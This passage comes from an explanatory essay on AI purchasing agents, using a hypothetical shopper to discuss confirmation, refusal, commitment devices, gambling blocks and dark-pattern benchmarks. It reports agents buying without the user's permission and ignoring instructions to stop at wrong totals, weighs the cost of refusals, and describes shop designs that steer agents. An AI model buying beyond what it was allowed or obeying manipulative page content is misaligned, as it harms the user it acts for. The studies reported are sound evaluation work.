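An agent that requires confirmation does all the shopping but leaves the final decision to the user. This would prevent purchases Callum didn't intend, but he might approve the noodles as readily as he asked for them.

People want to be asked before a purchase more often than AI models ask them. Shimizu and colleagues tested this with 270 cases involving clothes and hotels. They started with an ideal purchase, in which the item suited the shopper, the product information settled the shopper's main worry, the price was normal, returns were possible and there was no hurry. They then made one or two of these conditions worse. Even for the ideal purchase, people playing the shopper withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers.

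The sixteen models were far less cautious. When a person had not allowed an automatic purchase, the most careful model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, bought in 39% of cases, and the two least careful bought in 87%. When the instructions described an item as a poor match for the shopper's taste, the models bought it 89% of the time.

The models almost stopped buying when the price was 20% above the shopper's stated limit. Below the limit, the price made hardly any difference unless the shopper had told the model to be cautious. "Never bet more than £10" is therefore more likely to protect Callum than "be sensible with my money". When product information was missing or contradictory, the models almost never bought if told to buy only if certain, but bought in about 40% of cases if told to "just buy the best match".

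One of two remedies Shimizu and colleagues tried was a second AI model that checked whether the product information settled the shopper's concern and, if not, made the agent ask the shopper. With the most permissive instruction, this stopped every purchase based on weak information and needed 181 confirmations across all the models, compared with 657 if the agents had always asked. The agents' own judgement of the information would have caught only 60% of those purchases. However, the researchers created the gaps in the information themselves, so those gaps may have been easier to spot than ones on a real shop's website.

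The other remedy was to learn each person's own limits. After 30 to 40 answers from one person, a simple statistical model could typically predict 79% of that person's remaining answers about when an agent may buy automatically. The researchers also turned each person's answers into a short written policy and gave it to the shopping models. Unauthorised purchases fell for all sixteen models, by 18 to 55 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's rate fell from 74% to 20%. But the models also failed to make 36% of the purchases people would have allowed, up from 15%. The researchers tested the models on the same cases they had used to derive the policies, so new cases would probably be harder.

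One annotator answered all 270 cases, which let the researchers check whether limits learned for clothes would work for hotels. The predictions were right less than a third of the time, no better than guessing among the three options. An agent that has learned when Callum wants to confirm a takeaway should therefore learn separately when he wants to confirm a bet.

### Refusing, and the price of false alarms

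Software that blocks distracting websites is a familiar example of refusal. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight people who had tried blockers and other productivity tools. Seven were dissatisfied, mainly because fixed rules ignored what they were trying to do. One had to turn off a blocker to study with online videos, then got distracted and lost more time. A ban on takeaways would similarly block Callum's Friday curry, and if he switched it off to order the curry, it would no longer stop him ordering noodles on Tuesday.

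A more discriminating agent would still make mistakes. Suppose Callum makes 1,000 purchases and would reject 50 of them on reflection. The agent's detector catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It therefore raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Suppose also that preventing a regretted purchase is worth 20 points to him, a needless question costs him 5, and a wrongful refusal costs him 20. If every correct alarm prevents the purchase, then

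asking: 40 × 20 − 95 × 5 = 800 − 475 = +325

refusing: 40 × 20 − 95 × 20 = 800 − 1,900 = −1,100

The same detector makes Callum better off if the agent asks and much worse off if it refuses. Even with half as many false alarms, refusing would result in a loss of 150.

It is generous to assume that every correct alarm stops a purchase, especially when the alarm is only a question. If Callum changed his mind only half the time, asking would gain 400 points and lose 475, a net loss of 75. To break even, the question has to stop 59% of the purchases it correctly flags. The click in Nochenson and Grossklags' experiment cut purchases by only about 52%, even though almost nobody needed what was being sold. Milder responses have the same problem. If a line of text annoyed Callum by only 1 point but stopped one regretted purchase in ten, it would gain 80 points and lose 95.

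High accuracy can also be misleading when regretted purchases are rare. The detector in this example classifies 895 of the 1,000 purchases correctly, but an agent that never intervened would be right on 950. Choi and colleagues' assistant asks what a user means to do on their computer, then looks for distractions in screenshots. It was right 87.8% of the time on recorded sessions, but the researchers created the distractions by pairing one task's screens with another task's goal. These mismatches should be easier to detect than the difference between a good curry and a bad one.

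They then tried the assistant with 22 people for three weeks. Users spent an estimated 10.4% of their time off task, compared with 16.6% with only a simple reminder. The assistant evidently helped, but some users found the notifications a burden. An agent that asked Callum 135 questions, 95 of them pointless, would risk the same complaint. He might also start dismissing the questions without reading them, including the useful ones.

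The agent can avoid some of this by matching its response to the probability, p, that the buyer will regret the purchase. If the response always works, asking is worthwhile when p × 20 is more than (1 − p) × 5, so p must be above 20%. Refusing is worthwhile only when p is above 50%. The purchases flagged in the example have an average p of about 30% (40 out of 135), which justifies asking but not refusing.

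Bets placed straight after a loss could be different. Suppose Callum would reject 60 out of 100 of them on reflection. The same detector would flag 48 of those and 4 of the other 40, and refusing would gain 960 − 80 = 880. A question that worked half the time would gain only 480 − 20 = 460. The agent therefore has a good case for refusing, provided that it can stop the bet. If Callum can open the bookmaker's app and place the bet himself, refusing achieves nothing, so he would need to have chosen in advance a restriction that also covers the app.

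## Can people use an agent to bind themselves in advance?

The restriction Callum needs is a commitment device, which can be hard or soft. A hard device removes an option or penalizes its use, as when a bank declines payments to bookmakers or a savings account stays locked until December. A soft device leaves the option open and relies on people's reluctance to break their word. Callum might set a spending limit that he can lift in two taps, or ask for a reminder of what he said on Sunday.

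Economists have tested commitment devices for about twenty years, often on saving, smoking and exercise. The devices tend to change behaviour on average. But in most trials only a minority of people accept them, and many of those who do then fail to keep the commitment and lose money.

### Locked savings and forfeited deposits

The best-known trial of locked savings took place at a rural bank in the Philippines. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, describes an account whose holders chose a date or a target amount and could not withdraw anything until they reached it. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was its main attraction. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 opened one. After a year, the average savings of all 710, including those who turned the offer down, had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of the comparison group.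 The difference was 411 pesos, or about $8.

The average includes many people who gained little. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) points out that half of the account holders never made another deposit after opening the account. Of the 62 who chose a target amount, only six reached it within a year.

In his own trial, also in the Philippines, John offered clients a stricter account. They promised to deposit a fixed sum every week or two and chose a penalty that would go to charity if they stopped. About 27% of those offered the account took it. The offer raised bank savings by an average of 429 pesos across everyone who received it, nearly three times the effect of a locked account that John tested alongside it. Yet 55% of the clients who signed up broke their plan and paid between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of these failures came immediately after the client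 opened the account. Illness or lost work would have spread the failures across the whole savings period, so John thinks many clients had chosen the wrong contract.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tried forfeited deposits on smokers. A smoker paid into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Anyone who passed got the money back, and anyone who failed lost it to charity. Out of every 100 smokers offered the contract, 11 signed. About four of those passed the test and seven lost their deposits. The pass rate among all smokers with the offer was three points higher than in the comparison group, so most of the four probably wouldn't have passed without the contract. The advantage was still there in surprise tests a year after the start, when nobody had money at stake. Another group of smokers received wallet cards with unpleasant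 pictures of the harm smoking does, and the cards made little difference. (Karlan was president of stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.)

The economist Frank Schilbach ran a trial in India in which drinkers could make their payments depend on passing a blood alcohol test. According to John's review, 49% chose this when it was free and 32% when it cost them money. Those who chose it passed 63% of the time, a high rate by the standards of the review. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that summarises John's results, notes that more than half of adopters often fail, and calls this "the norm, not the exception".

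In one striking success from the review, about a third of data-entry workers accepted contracts that halved their day's earnings if they missed a target they had set themselves. Those workers hit the target 97% of the time. The researchers had set a large penalty, and the workers had chosen cautious targets. For Callum, that suggests a promise he can easily keep, such as no bets above £10 straight after a loss, backed by a penalty big enough to matter to him.

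### When the penalty is too small

John suspects that many of the savers failed because they chose penalties that were too weak. The noodles from Tuesday night show how this can happen. They are worth 10 to Callum now and cost him 15 later, so with his β at 0.6 he values the order at +1 on the night. Suppose he agrees on Sunday to pay a penalty P later if he orders. On Tuesday the order is then worth

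10 − 0.6 × (15 + P)

This is negative only if P is more than 10/0.6 − 15, or about 1.67. If the agent collected the penalty immediately, any amount above 1 would be enough, because β would not discount it.

Callum has to guess his own β when he chooses the penalty, and people tend to guess too high. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest and estimated an average β of 0.55. The members behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. The table shows how different guesses would affect Callum, whose true β is 0.6. The last column counts his pleasure and his later costs in full, as he would on Sunday.

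| β he thinks he has | Penalty he thinks he needs | Penalty he sets | What he does on Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | None, because he expects to resist | 0 | Orders | −5 |
| 0.65 | More than 0.39 | 0.5 | Orders and pays | −5.5 |
| 0.6 | More than 1.67 | 2 | Doesn't order | 0 |

Callum knows himself better at 0.65 than at 0.7, but ends up worse off. A compulsory minimum penalty could help or hurt him. If the agent set the minimum at 1, he would still order the noodles and his result would fall to −6, but a minimum of 2 would stop him from ordering them.

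Even people who judge themselves correctly may have good reason to refuse a penalty. On some nights Callum works late and has no food at home, so the same takeaway is worth 20 to him, and he will order it and pay the penalty. If his β is only 0.4, the penalty must be just over 10 to be effective. It then saves him 5 on each night it stops him from ordering and costs him 10 on each night he is right to order, so it is worth having only if he should order on fewer than a third of the nights. With a β of 0.6 and a penalty of 2, that limit rises to five nights in seven. A person with a worse self-control problem can therefore have less reason to sign up.

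John found the same pattern among the savers. People who were inconsistent over time and aware of their temptations were less likely to open the account. Those who did open one chose larger penalties and defaulted less.

### Who signs up

A gym experiment by Carrera and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that the wrong people often choose commitments. Members could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they visited the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. Someone who expects to follow their own plans gains nothing by adding the condition, but 64% accepted it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

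The researchers also offered the opposite contract, which paid $80 only if the member made fewer than 8, 12 or 16 visits. Between 27% and 34% accepted. A later version of the paper by Carrera and colleagues reports that around half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Since they probably didn't need both, some may have misjudged the contracts, and others may like saying yes or have assumed that anything a researcher offered was good for them.

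Small error rates can produce a lot of false demand. If only 5% of people want a contract but 10% of choices are mistakes, 14% will sign up, and about two-thirds of them won't want it.

The contracts did get people to exercise more. Members randomly assigned to the 12-visit condition went 3.5 more times over the four weeks. But Carrera and colleagues estimate that the people who chose the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 each on average, depending on the target. Many missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off their visits, then crammed them into the last days to avoid losing it.

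In two studies, teaching people how weak their self-control is did not increase their demand for commitment. In the gym experiment, members who saw their past attendance and learned that people there tend to overestimate their visits became more aware of their bias and less keen on the contracts. A study of volunteering listed in the AEA RCT Registry, a register of economics experiments, also corrected people's beliefs about their present bias without raising demand. Both results make sense if people who expect to fail don't want to pay for failing.

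The gym members did want some kind of help. They valued each extra future visit at $1.78 to $3.00, beyond any incentive payment. In the study's model, paying them for every visit produced the same increase in exercise with much less wasted effort and lost money.

Some people buy commitment they don't need, but failing to buy enough seems to cost people more. Ek and Samahita (2022), in *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, paid people to transcribe blurry Greek letters while YouTube videos played in pop-ups, and let them offer up to a dollar to have the videos removed. Forty per cent offered some money. Most participants still had to face the videos, so the researchers could compare each offer with the earnings lost to distraction. By that measure, 19% had offered too much and 48% too little, and the total loss from offering too little was nearly five times larger. Including the effort of resisting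 the videos would make the high offers look more sensible.

That effort could matter a good deal. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018), participants did a tedious paid task and could give up some of their earnings to read another participant's strange personal story. Between 23% and 36% wanted the story out of reach even though they expected to resist it. When they had to face it, all but one did resist. If Callum is like them, hiding the delivery app's late-night offers could help him even on nights when he wouldn't have ordered. An agent that counted only prevented purchases would miss this benefit.

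Take-up also depends on what people are offered and perhaps on how researchers ask. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, list more than 50 studies with take-up from 11% to 93%, and suspect that measurement explains part of the range. They plan an experiment on a food-ordering platform where people choose in advance which types of meal it will show them, which is close to what a purchasing agent could offer. They plan to ask people to state their preferences twice by three different methods, to see whether the demand is stable.

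### Limits, blocks and self-exclusion in gambling

*Hard vs. soft commitments* (Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues, 2024) directly compares hard and soft limits in an online game with 1,527 customers of the French national lottery operator. Players chose how many times to pump a virtual balloon. Each pump added €0.15 to the prize and one chance in 64 that the balloon would burst and the player would lose the prize. After five rounds, about half of the players could set a maximum number of pumps for the next five, knowing there was a 25% chance the limit would be binding. Otherwise, they could ignore it.

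Of the players who could set a limit, about 35% did, but only around 15% set one lower than their own earlier maximum.

Players had been choosing about 20 pumps on average. Those whose limits turned out to be binding cut this by 1.04, and those whose limits were not binding cut it by 0.60. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the experiment can't firmly establish that hard limits did better. Players with non-binding limits also strayed from them, and their average would have fallen by 2.16 if their limits had been enforced. People who refused a limit took slightly more risk than before, so there was no overall difference between players who had the option and those who didn't.

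Even these modest effects may not carry over to betting. Average winnings in the balloon game are highest at 32 pumps. The typical player already stopped before that point, so cutting back lowered their expected winnings, whereas a sports bettor who cuts back saves money on average.

The Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural research to public policy, tested soft commitments on gamblers' deposit limits, with less hopeful results. Gamblers wrote down a commitment and later received reminders of it by text message and on screen. Over the following 30 days, they deposited as much as gamblers who had seen the ordinary design. They were also less likely to set a limit, which suggests that asking for a written promise can put people off a limit they would otherwise have accepted. For someone like Callum, this trial deserves more weight than the balloon game because it measured deposits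 over a month.

Stricter tools already exist. Many British banks let customers block card payments to gambling businesses, and commonly wait 48 or 72 hours before lifting the block. The bank recognises these businesses by a code attached to the payment, so the block can miss bank transfers and payments through some electronic wallets. Self-exclusion goes further because the gambling companies turn the customer away. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme covers all online gambling companies licensed in Great Britain, but not unlicensed foreign sites. People can join for six months, a year or five years, and can't leave early.

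It is hard to tell from their users how much these tools reduce gambling. Many people turn to them after their worst losses, when they have already resolved to stop, so their betting might have fallen anyway. The strongest argument for the tools is that a ban still holds at eleven o'clock on Monday night, whatever Callum's mood. But it also stops his £10 bets on his own team, so he would have to decide whether the protection is worth giving those up.

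### What an agent could add

None of these trials used an AI agent, so its advantages have to be inferred from what went wrong with simpler devices.

An agent could make a rule depend on circumstances. Callum's rule might apply to bets placed within two hours of a loss, or to takeaways after ten o'clock when he finished work on time and has food in the freezer. This deals directly with the cost of flexibility. Take the case where his β is 0.4 and the penalty is 10, and suppose that half of the nights are ones when he should order. A flat penalty leaves him worse off by an average of

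0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 per night

If the agent recognised 80% of the nights when he should order and waived the penalty on those, he would instead gain

0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.5 per night

The calculation assumes that the agent never waives the penalty on a night when Callum shouldn't order. Real agents will make that error too, particularly if he encourages it.

Monitoring would also be cheaper, because an agent already has the details of the orders it handles. The smoking contract needed a urine test and a bank employee who visited most clients every week to collect deposits. An agent could also charge a small sum for each late order instead of setting a monthly target, which would avoid the kind of last-minute rush seen in the gym study. That study supports only part of this idea, since its better-performing alternative paid people for good behaviour instead of fining them.

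The agent could also correct a badly chosen penalty. John suggests that people may know from experience that they can't save unaided but not know how they will behave under a commitment. If Callum ordered noodles and paid the 0.5 penalty on each of the first four Tuesdays, it would be making his takeaways more expensive without stopping him from ordering them. The agent could then show him the record and propose either raising the penalty to 2 or dropping it.

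Exceptions need their own rules. The locked savings account allowed early withdrawals for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Clients had to produce a hospital bill, a death certificate or a letter from a local official, and nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. Callum will know exactly which excuse his agent accepts, so the agent could likewise check his work calendar and his last grocery delivery before waiving the penalty.

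### Arguing with one's own agent

An agent set up to restrain someone still takes instructions from that person. Suppose Callum is saving for a flat, and on Sunday he tells his agent not to let him order takeaways. On Tuesday night, he can tell it that he worked late, that the rule was a silly experiment or that he has changed his mind about the flat. He can also switch it off, open the takeaway app himself or use another agent that hasn't been given the rule.

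In the noodle example, the order is worth +1 to him that night if there is no penalty. If he can avoid the penalty by getting round the agent, and the immediate trouble of doing so is worth −h to him, he gains 1 − h. He will do it whenever h is less than 1, so raising the penalty from 2 to 200 would not stop him.

Some of that trouble can be psychological. In the balloon game, 42% of the players whose limits did not bind had gone above those levels before setting them, but only 30% did so afterwards, although nothing stopped them. The Philippine savers who had a target amount could have got round their lock by borrowing the missing sum from a friend for five minutes, showing that they had met the target and withdrawing everything. Ashraf and colleagues found no evidence that anyone did. Most savers also paid a small fee for a locked collection box that they could easily have broken open.

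A conversational agent may be a weaker barrier than a locked wooden box, because Callum can talk to it. Telling the agent "I worked late" is easier than breaking a lock, and he can do it without admitting to himself that he is breaking a commitment. An agent built to be helpful might also treat a well-phrased objection as new information about what he wants.

One remedy is to keep the rule in a separate program that accepts only the exceptions Callum listed on Sunday. The AI model that talks to him could explain the restriction and pass on a request to change it, but could not lift it. He could tighten the limits immediately, but any loosening would take effect after a delay. This doesn't settle why Sunday's instructions deserve priority, and the rule should lapse after a few months in case his goals change. To restrict a rival agent as well, someone who controls the money or the shop has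 to enforce the rule.

### Who should be able to lift the restriction?

If Callum can lift the limit himself after a three-day wait, he gets much the same protection as he does from planning ahead, because any match he was desperate to bet on will be over by then. But he could lift the limit once and leave it off. A better design would require him to confirm the change after three days and would restore the limit automatically a day later. The evidence for such long waits is indirect, since the delays in the online shopping experiments lasted seconds or minutes.

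A second person, such as Callum's sister, could hold the power instead. She could approve an unusual purchase that the rules didn't cover, and he might find it embarrassing to ask her for £50 to chase a loss. Giné and colleagues thought weekly visits from a deposit collector might have put useful social pressure on smokers, and they cite an earlier trial at the same bank in which deposit collection raised savings. But the smoking trial combined the visits with a financial penalty, so the effect of the visits alone is unknown. Few people may want this arrangement, since most participants in the Michigan research disliked the idea of needing someone's approval. His sister might also say yes to avoid a row, or say no because she disapproves of gambling.

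A bank's limit is the hardest of the three for Callum to talk his way out of, and it applies to every agent and app that uses the account. The spending controls that Visa and OpenAI have announced would cover less if they restricted only the agent's spending, because Callum could still enter his card number himself. But a bank knows little about a purchase beyond the business, the amount and the time, so it can't tell whether he has just lost a bet. It also can't stop him using an account elsewhere.

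Because these tools have different weaknesses, it makes sense to combine them, though none of the trials above tested a combination. Callum could block gambling on his main account, with a three-day wait to lift the block, and keep £10 a week in a second account for bets on his own team. The block would apply to any agent he tried to use on Monday night. He could leave the takeaway rules to his own agent, which has some chance of telling Friday's curry from Tuesday's noodles and does less damage when it gets one wrong.

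## Do dark patterns work on agents as they do on people?

Callum's rules about takeaways and bets deal with his own impulses, which the delivery app and the bookmaker design their pages to encourage. An agent that orders for him often has to read the same pages. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and consumer agencies abroad found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined.

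### How the designs work on people

Researchers classify dark patterns in several ways. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, use six types, which Callum might meet in these forms:

- **Sneaking** adds costs or products without clear consent. The delivery app advertises a £14 curry and adds a £4 fee on the last screen, or it ticks the box for a monthly membership in advance.
- **Urgency** creates time pressure. A countdown on a free bet starts again whenever it runs out.
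- **Misdirection** uses layout or wording to steer a choice. The button for a £50 stake is large and green, and the way to decline is a grey line reading "No thanks, I don't like winning".
- **Social proof** appeals to what other people do, such as "1,204 people backed this today", which may be invented.
- **Obstruction** makes an unwelcome choice hard work. Callum can open a betting account in a minute but has to phone to close it.
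- **Forced action** demands something extra first, such as agreeing to marketing messages before ordering.

The best-known experiment on people is by the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, who tested about 2,000 American adults. After a survey about privacy, the researchers told participants they had been signed up for a data protection plan that would be free at first and then charge a monthly fee. When participants could simply accept or decline, 11.3% accepted. In a mild version, which labelled acceptance as recommended and made people click through further options to decline, 25.8% accepted. In an aggressive version, which added several screens of information with timers and a confusingly worded final question, 41.9% accepted. If the plain version shows how many people wanted the plan, the design produced 56% of the sign-ups in the mild version and 73% in the aggressive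 one.

People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. Only the aggressive version made participants angry, so a seller who wants to keep its customers has good reason to choose mild designs. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments with similar results. Countdown timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older shoppers, and removing the opt-out button from cookie banners raised consent by more than 20 percentage points.

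### What the law forbids

US law has a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the FTC has used against misleading designs. In 2023 the agency sued Amazon, alleging that the company had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds.

A broader FTC rule would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required analysis. That left the FTC relying on a 2010 law that requires online sellers to disclose subscription terms, get consent and offer a simple way to cancel. Some states, including California, have stricter rules. A separate FTC rule on hidden fees took effect in May 2025, but it covers only live-event tickets and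 short-term lodging.

The European Union already prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and its Digital Services Act restricts manipulative design on online platforms. A further law, the Digital Fairness Act, is intended to target dark patterns and subscription traps, among other practices. The European Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree to it, so the law won't protect shoppers soon.

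Whether a practice breaks these laws depends mostly on whether it misleads consumers. It is less clear how they would apply to a page that misleads only a consumer's software.

### Agents and people on the same pages

Guo and colleagues compared agents with people by inserting dark patterns into the live pages of 55 websites, including shops, restaurants and airlines. They gave 29 people ordinary shopping tasks without mentioning dark patterns, and 25 of them believed the designs came from the websites. Five AI agents did the same kinds of task. People avoided the dark patterns 67.5% of the time and the agents 62.4–68.3% of the time, with no clear difference overall. The table shows how often each design failed.

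| Design | People avoided it | Agents avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Making the seller's preferred button more prominent | 100% | 95–100% |
| Apparently compulsory extra step | 92% | 83–92% |
| Fake social proof | 91% | 93–94% |
| Pop-up advert | 86% | 66–100% |
| Guilt-inducing wording | 85% | 83–97% |
| Advert disguised as part of the page | 60% | 45–84% |
| Trick wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| Preselected option | 44% | 13–37% |
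| Hidden information | 18% | 8–15% |

People and agents largely resisted designs that openly pressured them, but both did badly with designs that rely on inattention, such as a pre-ticked box or a fee hidden behind a link. The test for hidden information was strict, because anyone who didn't click the link failed, even if the fee wouldn't have changed their decision.

The participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online. Older or less educated shoppers would probably have done worse, so an agent that does only as well as the participants might still protect those shoppers.

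How an agent reads a page also affects whether dark patterns work on it. Some agents in the study saw only screenshots, while others also received the page's underlying code. The code helped agents find a faint button for closing a pop-up. But the software that marked out buttons for them sometimes cut off the small word "Advertisement" above a fake button, and two of these agents avoided disguised adverts less than half the time.

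Cuvin and colleagues found a much larger gap between people and agents. They tested 200 people and several agents on 700 tasks, some on copies of real pages and others on pages they generated. On the generated pages, dark patterns worked on people 31% of the time and on agents 60–79% of the time. Social proof worked in 18% of people's attempts and 60–94% of agents' attempts. The agents in the other study nearly always resisted it.

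Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. In the example that Guo and colleagues give, the social proof promotes a free trial that the user never asked for, so the agent can just decline. Cuvin and colleagues had an agent buy the "best" air fryer, and a pop-up warned that one model would soon be gone. With a low limit on reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed this as marketing. With a much higher limit, it again closed the pop-up but later reasoned that the message might be a clue to a worthwhile product, and it bought that model. An agent can treat a sales message as evidence when the request is vague, even though it has no fear of missing out.

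### Why a weak agent can look safe

Ersoy and colleagues tested six agents on TrickyArena, a set of mock shopping, news, streaming and health websites with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on or off. A single dark pattern on a page worked 41% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern.

The agents that fell for dark patterns least often were also the worst at their tasks. The researchers watched 50 recordings in which these agents failed a task without triggering the dark pattern. In most of them, the agent got stuck or gave up before the dark pattern could affect it. For example, an agent that can't reach the checkout won't pay for a warranty that the shop added to the basket without asking.

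This also complicates Cuvin and colleagues' claim that larger models and longer reasoning make agents more vulnerable. In one family of models, dark patterns worked 39% of the time on the smallest model and 74% on the largest. But the smallest completed only 12% of its tasks, so at least about half of its attempts ended with neither the user nor the website getting what they wanted. The largest completed 39% of its tasks. Larger models may therefore appear more vulnerable partly because they more often get far enough in a task to make a mistake.

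Dark patterns can also be more effective when several appear on one page. The agent BrowserUse ignored an advert asking for donations when it appeared alone, but clicked "donate now" when the page also had three obstructive pop-ups. The agent opened several of the pop-ups at once and kept using the page behind them, which a person usually can't do.

Warning agents about dark patterns helped only partly. Ersoy and colleagues added three kinds of warning to the agents' instructions. The most general was advice to be careful, and the most specific gave exact steps for avoiding a particular dark pattern. The exact steps cut the dark patterns' success rate by about 32%, to 43%. But they tried this on only two tasks, and a real shopper would rarely know in advance which trick to describe.

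Cuvin and colleagues had better results when a second AI model looked for dark patterns on each page and told the agent what to avoid. This reduced the dark patterns' success by 28.6% on average, compared with 12% when the agent's instructions included definitions and examples. Even so, some agents correctly identified a dark pattern and then did what it was designed to make them do. One recognized that a question about data sharing contained a misleading double negative, but still chose the wrong answer.

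### How newer models do

Models from 2026 are harder to steer, at least when the best product is easy to define. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces and gave agents requests that one product satisfied best. Each agent shopped with and without eight kinds of steering, including sponsored listings, late fees and low-stock messages. Every fact on the pages was true and available before payment. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time without steering and 17.3% with it.

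The results improved quickly from one model to the next. In the general shop with all the steering switched on, GPT-5 never bought the best product. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, did so 12% of the time with little reasoning, and GPT-5.6-Sol, from July, 52%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 90%. Cuvin and colleagues found the opposite with older models, although the tests differ too much to attribute the change to the models alone.

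The improvement disappeared when the catalogue grew to 2,112 products across 88 pages. GPT-5.6-Sol with extensive reasoning bought the best product 90% of the time without steering, but in none of 50 attempts with steering. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product that the shop had placed there.

The researchers also tested each kind of steering separately on GPT-5.6-Sol with little reasoning. The model made no mistakes in the shop without steering, but sponsored listings cut its success rate to 63%, biased ranking to 75%, late disclosure of the full price to 83%, and preselected extras and bundles to 90%. Messages about scarcity and popularity lowered it only to 98%.

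Placement affected what the agent bought as well as what it noticed. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top, the agent looked at it in all 60 attempts, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from 0.

These figures don't show how often agents fail in real shops. Li and colleagues chose the promoted products at random from all but the best one, so the shop's interests always conflicted with the buyer's. Real shops sometimes promote good products. But the researchers also left out false claims and fake reviews, which a real shop might use.

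A fixed shopping procedure helped much more than instructions describing the same behaviour. The researchers had the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing, and gave it a tool for checking whether its search was complete and its facts settled. In the large catalogue, this procedure raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate from 0% to 80%, while the instructions raised it to only 13%. The procedure also more than doubled the number of steps in the smaller shop, which is reasonable when choosing a washing machine but perhaps not when ordering a bowl of noodles.

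False information causes other failures. Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, tested agents on 45 shopping tasks with seven kinds of deception. GPT-5.1 was good at ignoring pop-ups and banners, but it completed checkouts where the total exceeded the sum of the items, delivery and tax, even when its instructions told it to check the sum and stop if the total was wrong. Ordinary software can do that sum reliably, so an agent's designer would be wise to put the check in a separate program that can block the payment.

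### What agents choose when the request is vague

A request like "Find me a good office lamp" has no single right answer, so the page's layout has more influence. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied such requests in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using a mock shop called ACES. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had to choose what would suit a typical person. The researchers ran 500 versions of the page for each of eight types of product. They randomly shuffled positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels, so they could measure each change's effect separately.

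They summarised the choices with a standard statistical model. Each product gets a score, U, which adds together the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. Then

chance of choosing product j = e^(Uⱼ) / (e^(U₁) + e^(U₂) + … + e^(U₈))

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of selection by e^1.06, or about 2.9. The label therefore raises a 10% chance of selection (odds of 1 to 9) to about 24% (odds of 2.9 to 9). The table shows how three changes affect a product that starts at 10%.

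| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

In the same model, Claude's score for a product falls by 1.62 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of its price, while the shop's own recommendation label adds 1.06. The seller could therefore multiply the price of a labelled product by e^(1.06/1.62), or 1.92 (a 92% increase), before the higher price cancelled the label's advantage.

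Labels saying that only a few items were left had no clear effect on two of the agents and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose a product. The agents were also less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored. But a sponsored listing usually comes with a better position, and position had a large effect. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to choose it. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column, and Gemini favoured the two right-hand columns. This fits Li and colleagues' result that an agent may respond negatively to the word "sponsored" and still buy what the shop puts at the top.

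Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Replacing the web page with a plain list of product data also made little difference, so the bias doesn't come from how the page looks. Telling the agents to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price, but they still favoured some positions.

The agents mostly chose a few products, and different agents favoured different ones. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two chose it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler were never chosen. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's choices shifted substantially between products, and it went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A routine update can therefore change what a provider's users buy, even if the provider doesn't intend to steer them.

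All three models are now old, so the exact figures probably no longer hold. The experiment also left out the buyer's own goals, and agents given a good set of goals should spread purchases more widely than agents asked to buy for a typical person. But it does show that an agent needs testing again after each update. Callum may have spent months correcting the agent's rules for takeaways, and the next version could apply them differently.

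### Which designs lose their force

Guilt works poorly on agents, and scarcity does little when the request is precise. If a shopper asks for the lightest laptop under £800, a warning that only two are left doesn't change which laptop fits the request. The agent has no such clear test if the shopper just asks for a nice laptop. Callum therefore has another reason, besides Shimizu and colleagues' results on price limits, to give his agent exact rules, such as "under £20 including all fees, and no extras".

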